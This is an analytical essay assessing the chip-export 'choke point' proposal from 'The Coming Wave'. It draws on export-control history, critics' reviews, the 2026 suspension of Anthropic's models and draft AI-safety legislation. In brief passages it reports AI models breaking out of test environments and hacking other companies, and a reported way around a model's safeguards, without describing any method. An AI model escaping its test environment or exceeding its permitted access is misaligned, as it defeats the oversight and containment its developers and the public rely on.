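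The more serious objection is that controls force Chinese companies to buy from Huawei and SMIC, which use the revenue to develop better chips until the choke point no longer exists. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The official target for making working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

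Defenders of the controls reply that China was subsidising its chip industry long before 2022 and would continue whatever the United States sold it. The Institute for Security and Technology found no sign that renewed chip sales were altering that effort, and Beijing's reluctance to allow imports of the H20 and H200 supports the point. This is a good reply to the claim that selling chips would keep China dependent, but a weaker one to the worry about revenue, because a ban gives Huawei customers who would have preferred Nvidia. By the dates Reuters reported, though, China would replace foreign EUV machines with its own only at the end of the book's five-year window or later, so substitution is mainly an objection to relying on the choke point beyond that window.

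China has a choke point of its own, since it refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in the magnets of motors and in chipmaking equipment. It first restricted two other materials, gallium and germanium. It announced that exporters would need licences for them in July 2023, three days after the Dutch published their chipmaking controls, and banned their sale to the United States in December 2024, a day after a new round of American chip rules. In April 2025 China responded to American tariffs by requiring licences for seven rare earths, and some carmakers soon had to halt production. When the United States allowed H20 sales again that July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the decision was part of the agreement on rare earths.

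In October 2025 China went further and claimed authority over foreign products containing even small amounts of its rare earths, much as the American rules do with chips. After Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, China suspended the October measures for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms on the list. The H20 decision in particular suggests that a government facing retaliation may trade away its chip controls long before the restricted country has built a substitute.

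### What the Netherlands got for hosting ASML

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. Reuters later reported that American officials, including Secretary of State Mike Pompeo, lobbied the Dutch to stop the sale. The licence expired in mid-2019 and the government did not renew it. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China.

The next dispute was over immersion lithography, the older technique that SMIC uses for its 7-nanometre chips. The Dutch and Japanese governments reached an understanding with the United States in January 2023, about three months after the American rule. The Dutch controls did not take effect until September, covered only the more advanced immersion machines, and let ASML ship under existing licences until the end of the year. Chinese customers used the time to stock up, and their share of ASML's machine sales rose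 from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 percent in the third.

The United States soon went beyond the narrower Dutch list. In October 2023 it claimed authority over exports of two older immersion models to advanced Chinese plants because the machines contained American parts. The Dutch government took over the licensing of those models in September 2024, under controls close to the ones the United States wanted. When BIS widened its claims over foreign chipmaking tools that December, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan because they had their own controls.

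Because the choke point, ASML, is based in the Netherlands, the Dutch could decide when the controls began and keep the company's trade in older machines. China still provided 36 percent of ASML's sales in 2024. But the Dutch could not refuse the controls, because the United States had its own choke point over ASML, which makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego and depends on other American parts.

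## Does the argument survive its critics?

Most reviewers of *The Coming Wave* judge its ten steps together and say little about choke points. The more detailed arguments about them come from people writing about American policy, usually without the book in mind.

### Containing what cannot be contained

In *AI's Wave* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024), Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs note that Suleyman and Bhaskar spend three-quarters of the book arguing that containment is impossible and then finish with a plan for it. Mitcham and Fuchs find the first part compelling and the plan naive. They wonder whether Suleyman suffers from "pessimism aversion", his own term for the habit of looking away from bad news. Brad Worley, a US Air Force captain who reviewed the book for a military journal, thinks Suleyman and Bhaskar undermine their case with examples of failed containment, such as the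 Ottoman attempt to restrict printing. He calls most of the plan's ten steps "grandiose and largely unattainable".

Both reviews are about the ten steps as a whole, and the contradiction does little to weaken the third, choke points, because Suleyman and Bhaskar concede that the technology will spread and promise only a delay. The Ottoman case gives them some support, since containment eventually failed there but only after a long delay. Muslim printers in Istanbul began printing books in Arabic script only in the 1720s, nearly three centuries after Gutenberg, although historians dispute how much a ban contributed to the delay.

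### Does denial speed up the race?

In his 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Suleyman himself asked what denying China the technology would mean for global stability, but did not really answer. He called the October 2022 export controls "a declaration of economic war" and said that people in Washington had come to see China as a fundamental threat rather than a competitor.

A dangerous capability first appears when the leader develops it, so denying chips to a follower does not delay its arrival. It can only delay when others get the capability, and it may not delay that by much. In Raschka's comparison, the best American downloadable model trailed the best Chinese one by 84 days, so without the Chinese models the public would have waited only about that much longer for a comparable model.

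Supporters of denial can reply that a lead lets the leader slow down. In Raschka's comparison, Moonshot was 93 days behind. If a Chinese developer started that far behind and kept its pace while American developers halved theirs, it would catch up after about 186 days. With a six-month lead, the Americans could go at half speed for a year. Both periods would probably be longer in practice, since followers learn from the leader's models and would slow down somewhat too. But OpenAI and Anthropic also compete with each other, and neither can slow down alone without losing ground to the other, so a government would have to slow them both.

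The American government has shown that it is willing to restrain a leading company. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reports that the department used national security export controls. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so the company switched both models off for everybody. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter did not explain its concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the method had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

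The dispute ended quickly. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos, then lifted the controls. Anthropic restored access on 1 July. It promised to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating ways to bypass AI safeguards.

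This restriction applied to finished models, not chips, and Anthropic could keep training new ones. It is still relevant to the book's proposal because an export rule aimed at foreigners also stopped Americans from using the models, within hours and without a new law. Stratfor warned that such interventions could slow American innovation and give Chinese companies a victory. Its warning also covered GPT-5.6, which OpenAI first released only to organisations vetted by the government. The Anthropic withdrawal lasted nineteen days, about a fifth of the 93-day gap. One interruption of that length does not change the race much, but a series of them could.

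A lasting limit on speed would need a statute, and a draft of one appeared in late 2026. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) introduced the SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence). Its three sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, want mandatory safety frameworks, civil penalties, and emergency powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

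The discussion draft goes further than any earlier bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes a clause that would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, make companies observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. Compute is the most obvious input, so this comes close to the general rate limit Suleyman and Bhaskar had in mind. The draft also improves on their idea, because a limit on capabilities would cover progress from better methods too, provided evaluators can measure what a company has built. The draft would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before even internal use.

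The bill has two weaknesses as an answer to the race objection. First, most of its measures would start only after 18 months, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028, close to the end of the book's five-year window. Second, it would bind only American companies, so the problem of a competitor 93 days behind would remain. Some people in the industry seem to recognize this. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement in July 2026 asking the government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research.

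The race objection therefore holds against denial as a way to slow AI in general. It would not apply to a limit that bound every developer, but no government has enacted one.

### Would anyone use the time?

Several reviewers doubt that governments could carry out the other steps, however long they had. Mitcham and Fuchs single out the proposed Apollo programme for AI safety. They cite the economist Richard Nelson, who contrasted putting a man on the moon with lifting people out of poverty. The moon landing was extremely difficult, but everyone could agree on what success meant. Mitcham and Fuchs think AI safety is more like poverty, and that money would not solve it.

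Joshua Huminski, reviewing the book for *Diplomatic Courier* in October 2023, finds the ten steps generally sensible but doubts that they are politically feasible. Congress could barely pass a budget at the time, and he saw very little chance of a global AI weapons convention. He expected governments, at best, to contain the damage from AI rather than the technology itself. Peter Khooshabeh and Robert Underwood, who reviewed the book for *Joint Force Quarterly* in January 2025, object to its reliance on nation-states. They argue that almost anyone could eventually use Chinese or American advances, so no state can contain the technology alone, and that effective containment would require states to give up some sovereignty.

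None of these critics argues against delay as such. But if they are right about the other steps, delay is worth much less.

Governments had made some use of the time by December 2026, mostly in the previous six months. The clearest progress is on audits, the second of the ten steps. Under an executive order of June 2026, the National Security Agency assesses models for advanced hacking ability, and developers of the most capable models are expected to give the government access for 30 days before giving it to other partners. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* examines the order in detail. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body, the SI Force, has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Congress is considering three serious bills but has not passed any of them.

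Chip controls probably deserve little credit for this. Don Beyer, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, cites "recent AI incidents" and expert warnings, while Jacobs complains of models that break out of test environments and hack other companies. If politicians act only when they see alarming capabilities, delaying those capabilities by six months also delays the response by six months, so nothing is gained. A delay helps more after an alarm, when people are already working on rules and defences and need more time to finish them. Technical research is a partial exception, since researchers can study today's models before Congress is alarmed enough to act.

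Suleyman and Bhaskar do not really confront that argument about timing. They want to use the choke point early because it will weaken as methods improve, but the political will to use the extra time may come late. This seems the most serious objection to delay itself, and the 18-month wait in the SAFE AI Act suggests that it applies even to legislators who are already worried.

### Models already released, and biology

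Chip controls cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. The June 2026 withdrawal worked because Fable and Mythos ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. If Anthropic had published the models' weights (their trained parameters), the letter could have stopped the company from distributing them further, but it could not have stopped people from using existing copies.

Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that Llama 2, the open-weight model Meta released in 2023, had not materially increased the risk of catastrophe and that he was glad it was available. He worried instead about models trained at a hundred to ten thousand times the scale. He expected a thousandfold increase within three years, so by his timetable those models should be arriving about now. He also accepted a critic's comparison of controlling open models to catching rain in one's hands, calling it "absolutely spot on",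 but wanted the discussion to start before the dangerous models arrived.

As another safeguard, he suggested that developers could remove material on biological and chemical weapons from the training data. He thought, but was not certain, that others would find it hard to restore the missing abilities later, so the safeguard would help even after a model's release. But every publisher of a capable model would have to do this, and chip controls don't make them do it.

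The coverage problem is worse in synthetic biology, the book's other main subject. Worley complains that the book lacks detailed discussion of the field and that the field drops in and out of its argument. Huminski repeats the book's warning that DNA synthesisers are getting cheaper, which will happen whether or not anyone restricts AI chips. Restricting chips might delay a future model that could help someone make a pathogen, but it would do nothing about the equipment, the published literature or existing models. Screening DNA orders is a more direct way to stop someone from making a pathogen.

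They would presumably reply that no single step covers everything, which is fair. But this limits the claim, because choke points would do little to stop someone who needs only one copy of an existing model, and that is the terrorist case that worries Suleyman most.

### Who decides?

A Just Security article on choke points builds on the work of the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who described how privileged states can control others' access to the central points of economic and information networks. It argues that the second Trump administration has made such control a general method of government, a "Chokepoint State" that uses it to reward allies, punish enemies and set rules.

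The June 2026 executive order lets the government and developers choose "trusted partners" who receive early access to the most capable models, but it never defines the term or specifies how long the early access lasts. The leading companies help write the framework, which may benefit them by protecting them from smaller competitors. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* adds that the administration reportedly finished the framework in August and then declined to publish it.

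Critics with quite different politics agree that rules are lacking. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the result as a de facto involuntary licensing regime, and Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes company-by-company interventions that cause major uncertainty. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* also raises the suspicion that the June order against Anthropic had a political motive. The Pentagon had earlier designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The administration gave security reasons for the order, and the suspicion remains unproven. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, a standard that could cover almost anything.

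Suleyman and Bhaskar concede part of this, and Suleyman told Wiblin that centralised power risks authoritarianism as bad as the chaos he fears from proliferation. He offers no test for deciding when containment would do more harm than proliferation.

A statute would answer the complaint about arbitrary decisions better than the complaint about concentration. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise due process and would let states adopt stronger protections. Just Security expects a mandatory regime to entrench the leading companies further, since they have the most influence over its terms.

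The United States needs Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean cooperation to control the whole chip supply chain, so those governments can bargain, but it needed nobody's agreement to make Anthropic withdraw a model used around the world. The events of 2026 have strengthened the power objection more than any other. It applies most strongly to a general rate limit, the version that best fits the book's purpose.

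### Suleyman's own position

Wiblin asked Suleyman how he could urge delay while Inflection was building one of the world's largest AI clusters. Inflection had close ties to Nvidia, the main choke point. Nvidia had invested in it in June 2023, as part of a $1.3 billion funding round, and Inflection planned a cluster of 22,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Suleyman replied that proliferation was the main danger, that abstaining would change nothing, and that taking part gave him influence, for instance at the White House. He promised that, when it became necessary, he would step back from autonomy and from recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that rewrites and retrains itself.

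One listener objected afterwards that selling access to a powerful model also spreads power, even if the company keeps the weights. The listener added that only a handful of companies were in the race, so a chief executive worried about extinction should at least have tried to arrange a joint slowdown before calling the race unstoppable. Both points are good. Suleyman's reply about abstaining works better as a case for regulation than as a defence of Inflection. If no company can slow the race by stopping alone, somebody has to restrain them all, and a choke point is one way to do that. But it does not follow that a company should build as fast as it can in the meantime.

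Suleyman's interests do not make his argument wrong. A company that has already ordered its chips can benefit from restrictions on later entrants, and he admitted to 80,000 Hours that his position on open-weight models was "a bit of a total conflict of interest". He hoped other people would make the argument too. Nvidia's stake in his company is more ambiguous, because safety conditions on Nvidia's chips would have burdened Nvidia itself.

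Since moving to Microsoft in 2024, Suleyman has talked more about containment than about chip controls. At the Aspen Ideas Festival that June, he warned that treating AI as a new cold war with China would become a self-fulfilling prophecy. The book, by contrast, uses the October 2022 controls as a model, though a general rate limit would be compatible with his warning. In 2023 he had said that Inflection was not trying to build a superintelligence. In November 2025 he announced a Microsoft team to pursue what he called humanist superintelligence. He wrote then that he had met nobody with a reassuring answer to how people would contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than them.

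Microsoft has taken corporate positions on chip exports that do not carry Suleyman's name. In February 2025 its president, Brad Smith, urged the Trump administration to drop the AI Diffusion Rule's limits on the number of chips that countries such as India, Switzerland and Israel could receive, but to keep its security standards for data centres. Later that year Microsoft backed the GAIN AI Act, a proposal to make chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China. Both positions would help Microsoft's business, because it buys large numbers of Nvidia's chips and rents them out in data centres around the world. Together they amount to denial for China and a form of conditional supply for most other countries, with no limit on how fast Microsoft itself may develop AI.
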